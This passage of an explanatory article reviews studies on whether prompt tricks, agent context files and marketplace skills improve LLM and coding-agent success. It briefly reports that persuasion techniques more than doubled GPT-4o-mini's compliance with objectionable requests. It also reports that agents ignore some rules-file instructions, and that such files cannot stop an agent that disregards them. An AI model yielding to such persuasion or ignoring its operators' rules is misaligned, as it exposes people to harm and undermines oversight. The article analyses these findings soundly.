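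Promising payment seems to have just as little effect on newer models. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and decoding letters. Each model did each task 20 times under each set of instructions. The models were right 68.6% of the time when the prompt promised $0.50 per correct answer, 68.1% when it ruled out payment, and 68.5% when it did not mention money. For a single model on a single task, the promise usually raised or lowered the score by no more than two answers out of 20.

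Other tests have given little support to an early finding that rude prompts work better. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) found that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of questions correctly when they insulted it and 80.8% when they were very polite. With only 50 questions, that gap amounted to two answers. When they repeated the test for a longer paper with the same title (2026), the gap shrank to 0.4 points. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons and better in five.

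In the longer paper, Dobariya and Kumar also tried threats on 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with ten runs for each tone. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) then used the same questions with a differently worded threat and an instruction to reason step by step. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost when a threat replaced neutral wording.

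| | First experiment | With step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.0 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | −11.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.3 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −6.7 | −1.2 |

The effect changed direction for three of the four models. For example, threatening Gemini 2.5 Flash improved its results under the first set of conditions but worsened them under the second.

Tone did change how much the models wrote. In the second experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote 80% more in reply to polite prompts than to neutral ones, and was slightly less accurate. Another Wharton study, *Call Me A Jerk*, also found that persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority raised GPT-4o-mini's compliance with objectionable requests from 33.3% to 72.0%. Users who notice effects like these have some reason to think tone matters, even if it doesn't make answers more accurate.

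### Large swings and a flat average

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the first in the Wharton series, shows how a trick can work for one user and still be poor advice. It tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each model answered every question 100 times with each of several prompts, including one that began "Please answer the following question" and another that began "I order you to answer the following question".

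GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 points between "please" and the order on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Meincke and colleagues picked out the largest differences from 198 questions, but gaps that big over 100 attempts are very unlikely to be chance. Across the whole set, the number of questions GPT-4o answered correctly every time was the same with both wordings. The share it answered correctly in most attempts was about four points higher with the order, which could be chance, whereas GPT-4o-mini did 6.6 points better with "please".

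Telling the model how to format its answer had a clearer effect. When the researchers removed that instruction, the share of questions answered correctly all 100 times fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o-mini, while the share answered correctly in most attempts hardly changed. The instruction made the models more reliable, but someone trying the prompt once would probably miss the difference.

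Adding words to a prompt can change the answer to a single question for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Salinas and Morstatter found that adding a space to the end of a prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers, while overall accuracy moved from 78.6% to 78.4%. Some users would have seen a wrong answer become right after adding a space.

The following ten questions are an invented illustration of how this can mislead people. The figures are success rates in percent.

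| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trick | 30 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 80 | 70 | 90 | 61 |
| With the trick | 90 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 61 |

Suppose 1,000 people try the trick, 100 on each question, and each runs their question often enough to measure both success rates accurately. Three hundred see a real gain, 300 see a real loss and 400 see no change. If half of those with a gain post about it, but only 5% of the others do, there will be 185 posts, 150 of them about gains. The average change across the posts is a 27-point improvement, although the trick's average effect is zero and nobody has reported anything false.

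The posting rates are guesses, but people who see no effect have little to write about. Most people will also measure less carefully than this. They may add a trick only after an ordinary prompt has failed, and then run it once. In the example, that second attempt succeeds 59% of the time, which could easily convince someone that the trick had fixed the problem, but asking again without the trick would succeed 46% of the time.

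The trick beats a plain retry here because failures come disproportionately from questions that the ordinary wording handles badly, and the trick happens to suit most of those. Trying different wording after a failure can therefore make sense, but that doesn't mean the trick belongs in every prompt or in a standing instruction file.

A user could do better by knowing in advance which questions a trick will help. The Wharton researchers found no reliable way to predict this for tips and threats. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), however, a system that chose an emotion to suit each question produced more reliable gains than fixed emotional openings, which usually changed average accuracy only slightly. If this result holds up, the benefit comes from matching the emotion to the question, so a user would not get it by copying one sentence.

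Belotti and colleagues' results don't rule out large swings on single questions either. Their software generated a new puzzle for each run, so averaging the 20 runs would have combined any puzzles where the promise of payment helped with any where it hurt.

### Publishing the best trial

Researchers can also give too much weight to a lucky trial. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced EmotionPrompt, which adds sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to a prompt. They tried 11 such sentences and claimed a relative improvement of 115%. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) noticed in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* that the published comparisons had focused on the best-performing sentence. When they averaged the original results over all the sentences, they got a relative improvement of 4.42% on BIG-Bench, one of the study's task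 sets, and 2.58% overall. In their own test of six models on 750 reasoning tasks, emotional sentences raised accuracy by an insignificant 1%.

Choosing the best of many trials makes even useless prompt sentences look effective. Suppose a model gets half of all questions right no matter what sentence a researcher adds to the prompt, and the researcher tries 11 sentences on a fresh set of 100 questions each. Each score will typically be about five points away from 50%, and the highest of the 11 will average about 58%. On new questions, the winning sentence would average 50%. A community can make the same mistake unintentionally if hundreds of people each try a different sentence and only the most impressive result circulates.

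### Acting as an expert

Prompts that give the model an expert persona have also spread widely. *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton study, found that telling the model it was a world-class expert did not reliably improve its accuracy on difficult academic questions. Personas with expertise in the wrong field sometimes lowered accuracy, and personas with little knowledge, such as a toddler, often lowered it.

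Personas change how answers read. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions with and without an expert role. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers out of five, blind to which prompt had produced them. When the researchers matched the role carefully to the question, depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, but clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy fell slightly, from 4.05 to 4.01. The answers were also longer, with more caveats and specialist terms.

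Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas raised a model judge's grades for open-ended answers in five of eight categories but lowered accuracy on MMLU. The shortest version of the persona reduced accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a longer one reduced it to 66.3%, though the longer versions also brought the largest gains in the judged categories.

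Expert personas made answers seem more impressive but reduced their accuracy, which may help explain why the advice stays popular. However, the graders were language models, and neither team measured how many people used each persona. Some users have good reasons to want an expert's manner. Xiao and colleagues found that matched roles improved the overall grade for medical questions, and Hu and colleagues raised a model's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9% by telling it to act as a safety monitor.

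### "Think step by step", then and now

Step-by-step prompting helped earlier models. A model that writes out its working can use each step when it writes the next. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to questions from 12 benchmarks and tested them on 17 models. According to Vaugrante and colleagues, accuracy improved by an average of 35.93%.

Two years later, Vaugrante and colleagues tested the same sentence on newer models and found no improvement on average. Again, some scores rose and others fell. Llama 3 70B did 8.67% better on one set of common-sense questions and 11.33% worse on another that required several steps of reasoning.

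One reason for the change is that many models now write out their reasoning without being asked. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open models to give only a final answer. On school mathematics questions, 43% of the replies still ran past a few words, and most of those contained reasoning. When the prompt gave no instruction about showing working, nearly every reply included it.

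Ariel and colleagues also forced direct answers by writing the start of the reply themselves and stopping the model a few words later. This let them separate the value of reasoning from the value of asking for it. On competition mathematics, step-by-step prompting raised the accuracy of Qwen4-Max, a leading commercial model with its reasoning mode off, by 16.0 points over forced answers. The gain was 2.7 points over answers for which they had merely asked the model not to show its working. Reasoning helped a great deal, but the model did most of it even without the step-by-step prompt. The flagship models of three leading developers now reason by default, and users can't turn reasoning off.

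The Wharton report on this trick, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, fits the same pattern. Models without built-in reasoning improved modestly on average, but their answers also became more variable. Reasoning models gained very little and took 20% to 80% longer. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) suggests the instruction may also interfere with how these models already tend to reason.

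*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models on 195 Python functions. A step-by-step instruction raised the number that Mistral-7B solved from about 68 to 74, but lowered Mistral-Large's from 79 to 76. The differences are small, and Mistral-Large is also a far bigger model, so its age may not explain the different result. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each solved one or two fewer functions with the instruction. A more laborious technique still helped GPT-4o, which solved about 90 functions instead of 83 when the prompt also included examples of correct and incorrect reasoning.

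Adding "think step by step" to a prompt was therefore good advice in 2022, but users may get almost nothing from it today. In Price equation terms, the loss comes from copying a configuration into new conditions, even if users chose well at the start. The advice can also persist long after it stops helping, because users who add the phrase to a prompt for a current model will usually get a well-reasoned answer and may credit the phrase for it.

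## Instruction files copied across code repositories

When a user adds a sentence such as "think step by step" to a context file, it applies to every later task in that repository. But a context file can also hold facts specific to the project, such as the command that runs its tests, so there is more reason to expect a benefit from a context file than from a borrowed sentence.

### What the files contain

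AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md are text files usually kept at the top level of a repository. AGENTS.md is an open format for several agents, including OpenAI's Codex, and CLAUDE.md is for Anthropic's Claude Code. The scaffold loads the file into the model's context when a session starts, and the text stays there from then on. Unlike a skill's full instructions, the file takes up context space in every session.

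The code editor Cursor has its own instruction format, Cursor rules, and developers usually split their rules into several short files. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Jiang and Nam (2025) found an average of 4.7 such files per repository across 401 repositories. One example requires the agent to use a particular styling library whenever it works in a website's components folder.

For *Agent READMEs* (2025), Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues collected 2,303 context files from 1,925 repositories. The median length ranged from 336 words for AGENTS.md to 535 for GitHub Copilot's equivalent. The team labelled the contents of 332 files by hand and found testing procedures in 75.9% of them, details of how to write the code in 70.8%, a description of the architecture in 68.1% and build commands in 63.0%. Only 14.8% covered security. Developers had changed most of the files at least once after creating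 them, typically adding far more text than they removed.

### How the practice has spread

The figure of 60,000 open-source projects dates from early 2026 and doesn't show what share of projects have such a file. In October 2026, Zarzycki checked 22,854 active repositories with at least 1,000 stars (*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, 2026). Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file at the top level, as did 59.6% of the 89 with the most stars. Only 1.5% had Cursor rules. AGENTS.md may extend its lead because Claude Code began reading it in September 2026.

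Projects rarely copy the text of each other's instruction files. Zarzycki found that 3.4% of repositories with these files shared a paragraph word for word with repositories from at least two other owners, and 1.0% had a near-duplicate of another owner's file. By comparison, about half of all SKILL.md files are exact copies. This count would miss reworded text, but developers seem to mostly copy the practice of keeping a file and then fill it with their own material. Agent makers encourage this practice. Several agents have a command, usually called /init, that makes the agent write the file, and 15.8% of the repositories with these files show signs of its use.

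Keeping several files can also leave agents with different instructions for the same project. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, compared 386 pairs of matching sections from repositories with instruction files in more than one format and found that 16.1% gave divergent guidance. In Dawarich, an application for tracking location history, AGENTS.md specifies one tool for formatting JavaScript and CLAUDE.md specifies another.

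### Success with and without a file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the files help agents complete real programming tasks. The first task set, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 issues from 11 popular Python projects without context files. The researchers built the second, CTXBench, from 138 past changes to 12 less well-known Python projects whose developers had written context files. Many of those changes lacked adequate descriptions or tests, so an agent wrote new ones and the researchers checked them.

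Each agent attempted every task once without a context file and once with one that a model had generated using the recommended command. On CTXBench, it also attempted each task once with the developers' own file. An attempt succeeded if the resulting code passed all the tests. The table gives success rates in percent.

| | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Codex, GPT-5.2 | Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | Average |
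|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, no file | 59.9 | 56.6 | 47.7 | 31.1 | 48.8 |
| SWE-bench Lite, model-written | 58.7 | 54.4 | 47.6 | 32.4 | 48.3 |
| CTXBench, no file | 73.2 | 65.2 | 54.3 | 45.7 | 59.6 |
| CTXBench, model-written | 65.2 | 68.1 | 50.7 | 47.1 | 57.8 |
| CTXBench, developer-written | 70.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 53.6 | 62.0 |

Neither developer-written nor model-written files made a statistically significant difference compared with no file, though developer-written files did significantly better than model-written ones, by about four points. Judging from the p-value of 0.21, the true average effect of developer-written files compared with no file could plausibly be anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about six, so a modest benefit is still possible.

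The effect on cost was clearer. Model-written files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench, and developer-written files raised it by about 19%.

One reason for the small effect on success may be that the files repeat what agents can already find. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation from the CTXBench projects, model-written files improved success by 2.7% on average and outperformed developer-written ones. A developer whose project has no documentation could therefore add a model-written file, see a real improvement and recommend the practice to others whose projects are well documented.

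### Why a busier agent can mislead

The agents followed the instructions in the files. With a context file, they ran more tests and searched and read more code. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. GPT-5.2 also produced 20% more reasoning text with developer-written files. But the agents didn't reach the code they needed to change any sooner, even though many files included an overview of the repository.

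Someone watching would see the agent use the project's own tools, check its work and explore more carefully. They could confirm the change by comparing the agent's actions with the file, and could reasonably conclude that the file had made the agent better. It would be much harder to see whether the results had improved. On CTXBench, the average success rate was 62% with the developers' file and 60% without it, a difference too small to notice in everyday use.

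Another experiment suggests that some of the extra work was wasted. Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing instructions from model-written files and ran GPT-5.2 again. The cost per task fell by 21% on CTXBench and 16% on SWE-bench Lite. The success rate went from 68.1% to 66.7% on CTXBench and from 54.4% to 57.7% on SWE-bench Lite, but neither change was significant.

Nobody in this study judged the agents by watching them, so the effect on observers is an inference. It fits the earlier evidence that people accept a web agent's wrong answers when its process looks reasonable, and that developers misjudge how much AI changes their speed.

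### Two agents on three repositories

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on tasks from three Python repositories. The agents worked with no context file, with the full AGENTS.md text always in context, or with a folder of reference pages they could open when needed. They attempted each task three times under each condition, which gave 288 usable runs. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed the projects' own tests.

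| | Claude Code (15 tasks) | Codex (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 53.3 | 58.8 |
| Full file always in view | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Reference pages on request | 55.6 | 52.9 |

Neither agent showed a detectable gain. Khatri bounds any difference between conditions at less than 10 percentage points for Claude Code and less than 15 for Codex, but with so few tasks these bounds are weak evidence. In the study's own simulation, an experiment of this size detected a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. The study is also not fully independent of *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, since both use tasks from opshin, a compiler project.

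The failed runs partly explain this. Khatri examined the ones that nearly passed and found mistakes of design and execution rather than missing facts about the project. In one task, the agent needed to renew a login token before it expired but wrote code that tried again after a failure, a mistake that a general description of the repository would not have prevented.

Context did change how Claude Code worked on opshin, whose file contains a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt. This fell to 2.44 with the full file and 1.67 with the reference page, and the average attempt took about 34 minutes instead of 45. The saving appeared in only one of the three repositories and only for Claude Code, and Khatri found it while looking for explanations after the main analysis. Still, it is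 consistent with the extra testing in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, since agents tend to act on what the files contain, testing more when advised to run tests and less when warned that the suite is slow.

### Studies that found benefits

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, had Codex recreate 124 small changes that ten projects had already accepted. With an AGENTS.md file, the median running time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds (28.6%), and the median amount of text the model generated fell by 16.6%. The researchers looked through 50 of the results to make sure that the agent had made a real attempt, but didn't test whether the code was correct. Codex may have worked faster because the file helped it find the relevant code, or because it did less checking.

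These savings seem to conflict with the higher costs in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. The choice of tasks and files may explain some of the difference, since Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines and chose files that described the project's structure and conventions. But in Khatri's experiment, context made almost no difference to how long Codex took. Whether a file saves time probably depends on its contents and the size of the task.

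Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, report the largest gain in success. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on 58 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that it had previously solved in one or two of three attempts. It solved 50.0% without rules and between 56.9% and 63.8% with seven different sets of rules. It solved 63.8% both with carefully chosen rules and with files drawn at random from GitHub. Rules for the wrong kind of project worked about as well as rules for the right kind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any instructions at all make the model work more carefully.

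A low baseline could also explain the result. Individually, none of the seven sets was significantly better than no rules. The researchers note that all seven improved on the baseline, which would be unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent, but all seven were compared with the same 58 runs without rules. In their next experiment, on the same number of tasks, the agent solved 60.3% without rules. Against that baseline, the best set would have gained 3.5 points instead of 13.8, and four of the seven would have scored below it.

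### Conventions and safety rules

Developers who keep context files often defend them for reasons other than test results. A change can pass every test and still break the project's naming scheme, use the wrong database tool or rewrite code that nobody asked the agent to touch. If a file prevents this, reviewers have less to correct, but the experiments above would not measure that benefit.

This reply is partly right. Gloaguen and colleagues themselves recommend files for requirements that an agent can't learn from the rest of the repository. Such requirements are common. For example, Zarzycki found that 36.7% of files with rules on commit messages, the notes that accompany each change, require a standard format. But much of the typical file covers building, testing and architecture. That guidance should help the agent write correct code, which tests can measure.

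Agents also don't follow every convention. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) wrote scripts to check individual instructions against 6,541 commits that agents had made in 268 repositories. Agents complied more often than not, but the instructions divided sharply into those they followed consistently and those they almost never followed. Compliance doesn't show that the file caused it, since agents might have followed some of the conventions anyway. A fairer test would give agents the same tasks with and without the file, and score how well they follow the conventions as well as the code they write.

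Some rules may make an agent less likely to complete its task. Zhang and colleagues removed 18 rules one at a time. The three that had helped were all prohibitions, such as not refactoring unrelated code, and the four that had hurt were all positive instructions, including one to follow the project's code style. This pattern is suggestive at best, because the study used only 35 tasks and the pattern disappears if the researchers count only effects of more than ten points. If it holds up, a project may have to choose between consistent style and a slightly higher pass rate, and could sensibly choose the style.

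The argument is weaker for safety. Few files contain security rules, and an instruction can't stop an agent that ignores it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, concludes that a rules file acts as advice whose effect depends on the agent. A project that needs a guarantee should use a separate control to block forbidden actions.

### Whether better files spread faster

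These studies measure whether a popular practice helps, but not whether better files gain more users than worse ones. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* comes closest to testing this, in one comparison. The agent solved 60.3% of tasks with the most-starred community rules and 63.8% with the files drawn at random. The difference is two tasks out of 58, which is far too small to show whether stars identify better rules.

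Context files may also be a poor place to look for selection between texts, because so few projects share the same text. Most files have one user and never gain another, so growth, in the Price equation's sense, hardly varies between files, whatever their quality. The habit of keeping a file did spread, encouraged by the companies that make the agents, before anyone had published a controlled test of whether keeping one helps.

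## Do the most installed skills improve task success?

Skills are better than context files for studying selection between texts, because many people install the same skill. Marketplaces also publish install and download counts, so anyone could check whether the most installed skills raise success rates the most, but nobody appears to have published that comparison. Researchers have instead tested hand-picked skills, skills from a marketplace leaderboard, skills with at least 100 downloads, and skills from repositories with many stars. The popular skills in these tests helped a little on average or not at all, and the same skill could help one pairing of model and scaffold and hurt another.

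### The supply of skills

Marketplaces list far more skills than anyone could try. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that skills.sh tracked more than 90,000 skills in early 2026 and more than 1.55 million by September. For *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 76,780 records in August from ClawHub, the OpenClaw agent's registry, and 47,645 from claude-plugins.dev, a community directory for Claude Code.

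Most skills are small. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 767,000 skills and found that 60% consisted of only the SKILL.md file. The median file had roughly 800 words.

Agents normally have to choose a relevant skill from short descriptions. But *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark, points out that nearly all the evidence that skills help comes from tests that give the agent a suitable one.

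### What hand-picked skills can do

SkillsBench has 87 tasks, such as estimating flood risk from river measurements or comparing hedge funds' official filings. Each comes with skills that its contributors chose and a script that checks the result. Li, Liu and colleagues ran every task three times with the skills and three times without, using 18 pairings of model and scaffold. With the skills, the average success rate rose 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every pairing improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. An earlier version with seven pairings, which *SoK* (2026) summarises, found a gain of 16.2 points.

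On the flood task, agents without the skill improvised their statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill raised the pass rate to 68.5% by giving them the probability distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for floods and the commands for fitting it. Gains from skills were smaller where models already knew the usual methods, averaging 11.6 points in software engineering compared with 28.8 in natural science.

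These results show what good, well-matched skills can do, not what a typical download does, because the benchmark excludes tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. It also uses skills that scored at least 9 out of 12 on its own quality scale, on which public skills average 6.2. Even so, skills lowered the average success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks.

Longer documentation did not make a skill more useful. Tasks with skills of ordinary length gained 21.5 points, while those with the longest documentation gained 0.7. This evidence is weak because only five tasks were in the longest group, but it gives adopters little reason to choose a skill because its file looks exhaustive.

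Agents did worse with skills written by agents than with no skills. Li, Liu and colleagues had one agent write skills for a task and then gave only those skills to a fresh agent. In the three pairings they tested, success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without skills. Bad advice was only part of the cause, because in 10 of 12 runs examined with Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never looked at the new skills. With Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up the run before any work on the task was finished.

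One of these skills wrongly stated, with confidence, that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres. The agent's answer was off by a factor of a thousand, although the benchmark's makers later changed the checker to accept that reading too. Marketplaces may hold many AI-generated skills. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) found explicit signs of AI generation in at least 14.4% of 138,000 public SKILL.md files. Publishers may have tested or corrected those files first, whereas nobody tested or corrected the skills in the experiment.

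### Searching a large library

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) made SkillsBench more like ordinary use in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*. They gathered 34,198 skills through skills.sh and a second directory, then ran 84 of the benchmark's tasks three times under each condition. The table gives success rates in percent, and "curated" skills are the ones that come with SkillsBench.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
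|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |
| Curated skills, agent must load them | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Curated skills, agent decides | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Agent searches a library that includes them | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Agent searches a library without them | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |

Claude's success rate fell by four points when it could choose which skills to open, because it opened all of a task's skills in only 49% of runs. Having to search the library removed most of the remaining benefit. Without the curated skills, agents could find only general-purpose ones. Claude's success rate rose by 3.0 points with these and the other two models' fell slightly, but differences that small could be chance. Claude opened a skill it found in only 16% of those runs.

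The same library did somewhat better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work not designed around skills. Claude improved from 57.7% to 61.4% and Kimi from 46.6% to 50.6%, while Qwen fell from 44.7% to 44.2%. Claude reached 65.5% when it first attempted each task and then rewrote the skills for that task, though some of that gain may have come from the practice attempt.

Better search may not be enough to recover the lost benefit. *SkillFlow* (2025), which introduces its own search system, tested a library of 35,129 community skills and attributed the loss more to the skills' quality than to the difficulty of finding them.

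### Skills from a marketplace leaderboard

Han and colleagues came closer to testing popular skills. They chose 98 programming skills from the category leaderboard of another marketplace, mcpmarket, selecting those with results that automatic tests could check and excluding those whose output was a matter of taste. For each skill, a language model wrote ten tasks in a real code repository, based on the skill's stated scope. Four pairings of model and agent attempted every task once with the skill and once without, and the researchers recorded the share of checks each result passed.

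With the skills, the average success rate rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills helped significantly, two did significant harm and 92 had no significant effect. The conditions favoured the skills, since the tasks were based on what each skill was claimed to do and the agents were told to load them.

The researchers classified each skill by the average of its ten differences, one per task. If a skill does nothing, a five-point gain on a task is as likely as a five-point loss, so all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the differences are equally likely. A skill counted as helpful or harmful if fewer than 5% of these assignments gave an average at least as far from zero as the real one. On average, up to five of 98 useless skills would pass this test by luck, and only six skills passed, so some of the six may be false alarms. With ten tasks per skill, the test could also have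 missed modest effects.

The largest gain, 17.7 points, came from viper-configuration, a skill that describes a standard library for reading a program's settings. The skill probably helped by leading agents to use that library, which they did in all 40 runs with the skill but only 20 of the 40 without it. The asyncio-patterns skill, which covers a way of running Python operations concurrently, lowered scores by 17.0 points, with similar losses in all four pairings.

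A skill can do harm even when its content is relevant. One task asked for four automated workflows in a folder called ci. A skill for GitHub workflows contained a template that almost exactly matched the task, but the template's first line placed the file in GitHub's usual folder. Without the skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 put the files where the task asked and passed all 16 checks. With it, the model copied the template's location and failed 14 of them. Someone who opened the files without checking their location might not have noticed the problem.

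### The same skill in different agents

A skill's value depends partly on what the agent would have done without it. One skill in Han and colleagues' test covers a tool for testing JavaScript. Codex with GPT-5.4-mini installed the tools it needed to run the project's tests in only four of ten tasks without the skill but in all ten with it, and its score rose by 41.3 points. The other three pairings of agent and model already installed the tools in nine or ten of their runs without the skill, and their gains were small or inconsistent.

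Changing only the scaffold can also change how much skills help. On SkillsBench, the curated skills raised Claude Opus 4.7's success rate by 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source agent. Cheng and colleagues tested this more systematically by running three models in each of three scaffolds. They used the 87 SkillsBench tasks and their accompanying skills, with three runs per condition. The table shows the success rate in percent without and with skills.

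| | Codex | OpenClaw | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42.2 → 54.0 | 30.7 → 47.9 | 24.1 → 43.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.1 → 44.4 | 35.6 → 50.2 | 36.4 → 48.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.3 → 6.9 | 3.4 → 17.2 | 13.4 → 24.5 |

All nine pairings improved on average. But on 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills raised success in at least one pairing and lowered it in at least one other.

That percentage probably overstates how often the skills truly help some agents and hurt others. Suppose a skill has no effect and every pairing passes a task half the time. With three runs in each condition, a pairing will show an apparent gain about 34% of the time and an apparent loss equally often. Across nine pairings, the chance of at least one apparent gain and one apparent loss is about 95%. Real agents pass many tasks nearly always or hardly ever, so chance produces fewer mixed results than this example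 suggests, but some of the 32 mixed results must still be noise.

Other cases are much clearer. In one, the agent had to arrange exams into a timetable. It could use any method, but the skills recommended integer programming, in which the agent writes the timetable's rules and goals as equations over whole numbers and uses a solver program to find the best solution. This is good advice for someone who can write the equations correctly and get the solver to finish in time.

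DeepSeek in Codex passed all three runs without the skills but ran out of time in all three with them. In one run without the skills, it used simulated annealing, which starts from a rough timetable and improves it through many small changes. In one run with them, it left some of the numbers out of the equation for the goal, corrected the mistake, and then debugged the search until time ran out. GPT-5.5, also in Codex, passed all three runs with the same skills. When its solver stopped early in one run, it switched to a simpler method, kept a timetable that worked, and checked the files before finishing.

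Li, Liu and colleagues found that the problem extended beyond DeepSeek. Scores on the same exam task fell by an average of 7.4 points across 18 pairings, one of the two largest drops on SkillsBench. They recommend that skills state when their method doesn't apply and offer a lighter alternative. A developer with a strong model could recommend the timetabling skills in good faith to someone whose agent would fail because the skills slowed it down too much.

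### Choosing among marketplace skills

Cheng and colleagues then tested skills that people might find in a marketplace. Of the 124,425 records they collected, 113,972 were complete, and 65,048 of those had at least 100 downloads. Removing duplicates and skills in other languages left 37,596. They took 100 downloads as evidence that people used a skill, but did not compare task success at different download counts.

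This test used only the 23 tasks that come with a single skill, so that problems with combining skills would not affect the comparison. For each task, a keyword search found 200 candidate skills, and a comparison of meaning narrowed these to 50. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the candidates and picked and ranked the five most relevant. The researchers ran each task with each of those five skills, with the benchmark's own skill and with no skill, in three pairings, three times each. The table gives success rates in percent.

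| | GPT-5.5 in Codex | DeepSeek in OpenClaw | Qwen in OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 36.2 | 29.0 | 17.4 |
| Benchmark's skill | 49.3 | 44.9 | 18.8 |
| Most relevant marketplace skill | 42.0 | 40.6 | 14.5 |
| Second | 40.6 | 39.1 | 20.3 |
| Third | 43.5 | 37.7 | 14.5 |
| Fourth | 37.7 | 42.0 | 15.9 |
| Fifth | 37.7 | 36.2 | 17.4 |

This is the most favourable evidence for reasonably popular skills. Averaged over all five places, these skills raised success by about 4 points for GPT-5.5 and 10 for DeepSeek, and lowered it by about 1 for Qwen. The agents were told to consult the skill, which makes this an easier test than leaving them to notice it.

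Skills ranked as more relevant were not reliably more useful. In 16 of the 69 combinations of task and pairing (23.19%), the top-ranked skill did worse than at least one of the other four. Chance would produce some of these cases, since the top-ranked skill was compared with four others and each skill had only three runs. In 42 of the 69 combinations, all five skills had the same success rate.

Some top-ranked skills matched the subject of a task without covering the work. In one task, the agent had to clean a set of medical laboratory results by removing incomplete rows, repairing number formats and working out which values were in the wrong unit. The top-ranked skill converted medical units, but only if the agent already knew the original unit. The second-ranked skill included rules for dropping incomplete rows and a file of normal ranges, which an agent could use to spot values in the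 wrong unit.

To capture this difference, Cheng and colleagues had a language model break each task into its basic operations and judge how well each skill supported them. An operation scored 1 if the skill fully supported it, 0.5 if the agent had to add some logic of its own, 0 if the skill offered no support, and −1 if its procedure broke one of the task's rules. The skill's score is

Match = (F + 0.5P − C) / N

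where F, P and C are the numbers of operations with full, partial and conflicting support, and N is the total. Suppose a cleaning task has six operations. A unit converter that supports one fully and one partially scores 1.5/6 = 0.25. A cleaning skill that supports three fully and two partially scores 4/6 = 0.67 and moves ahead of it.

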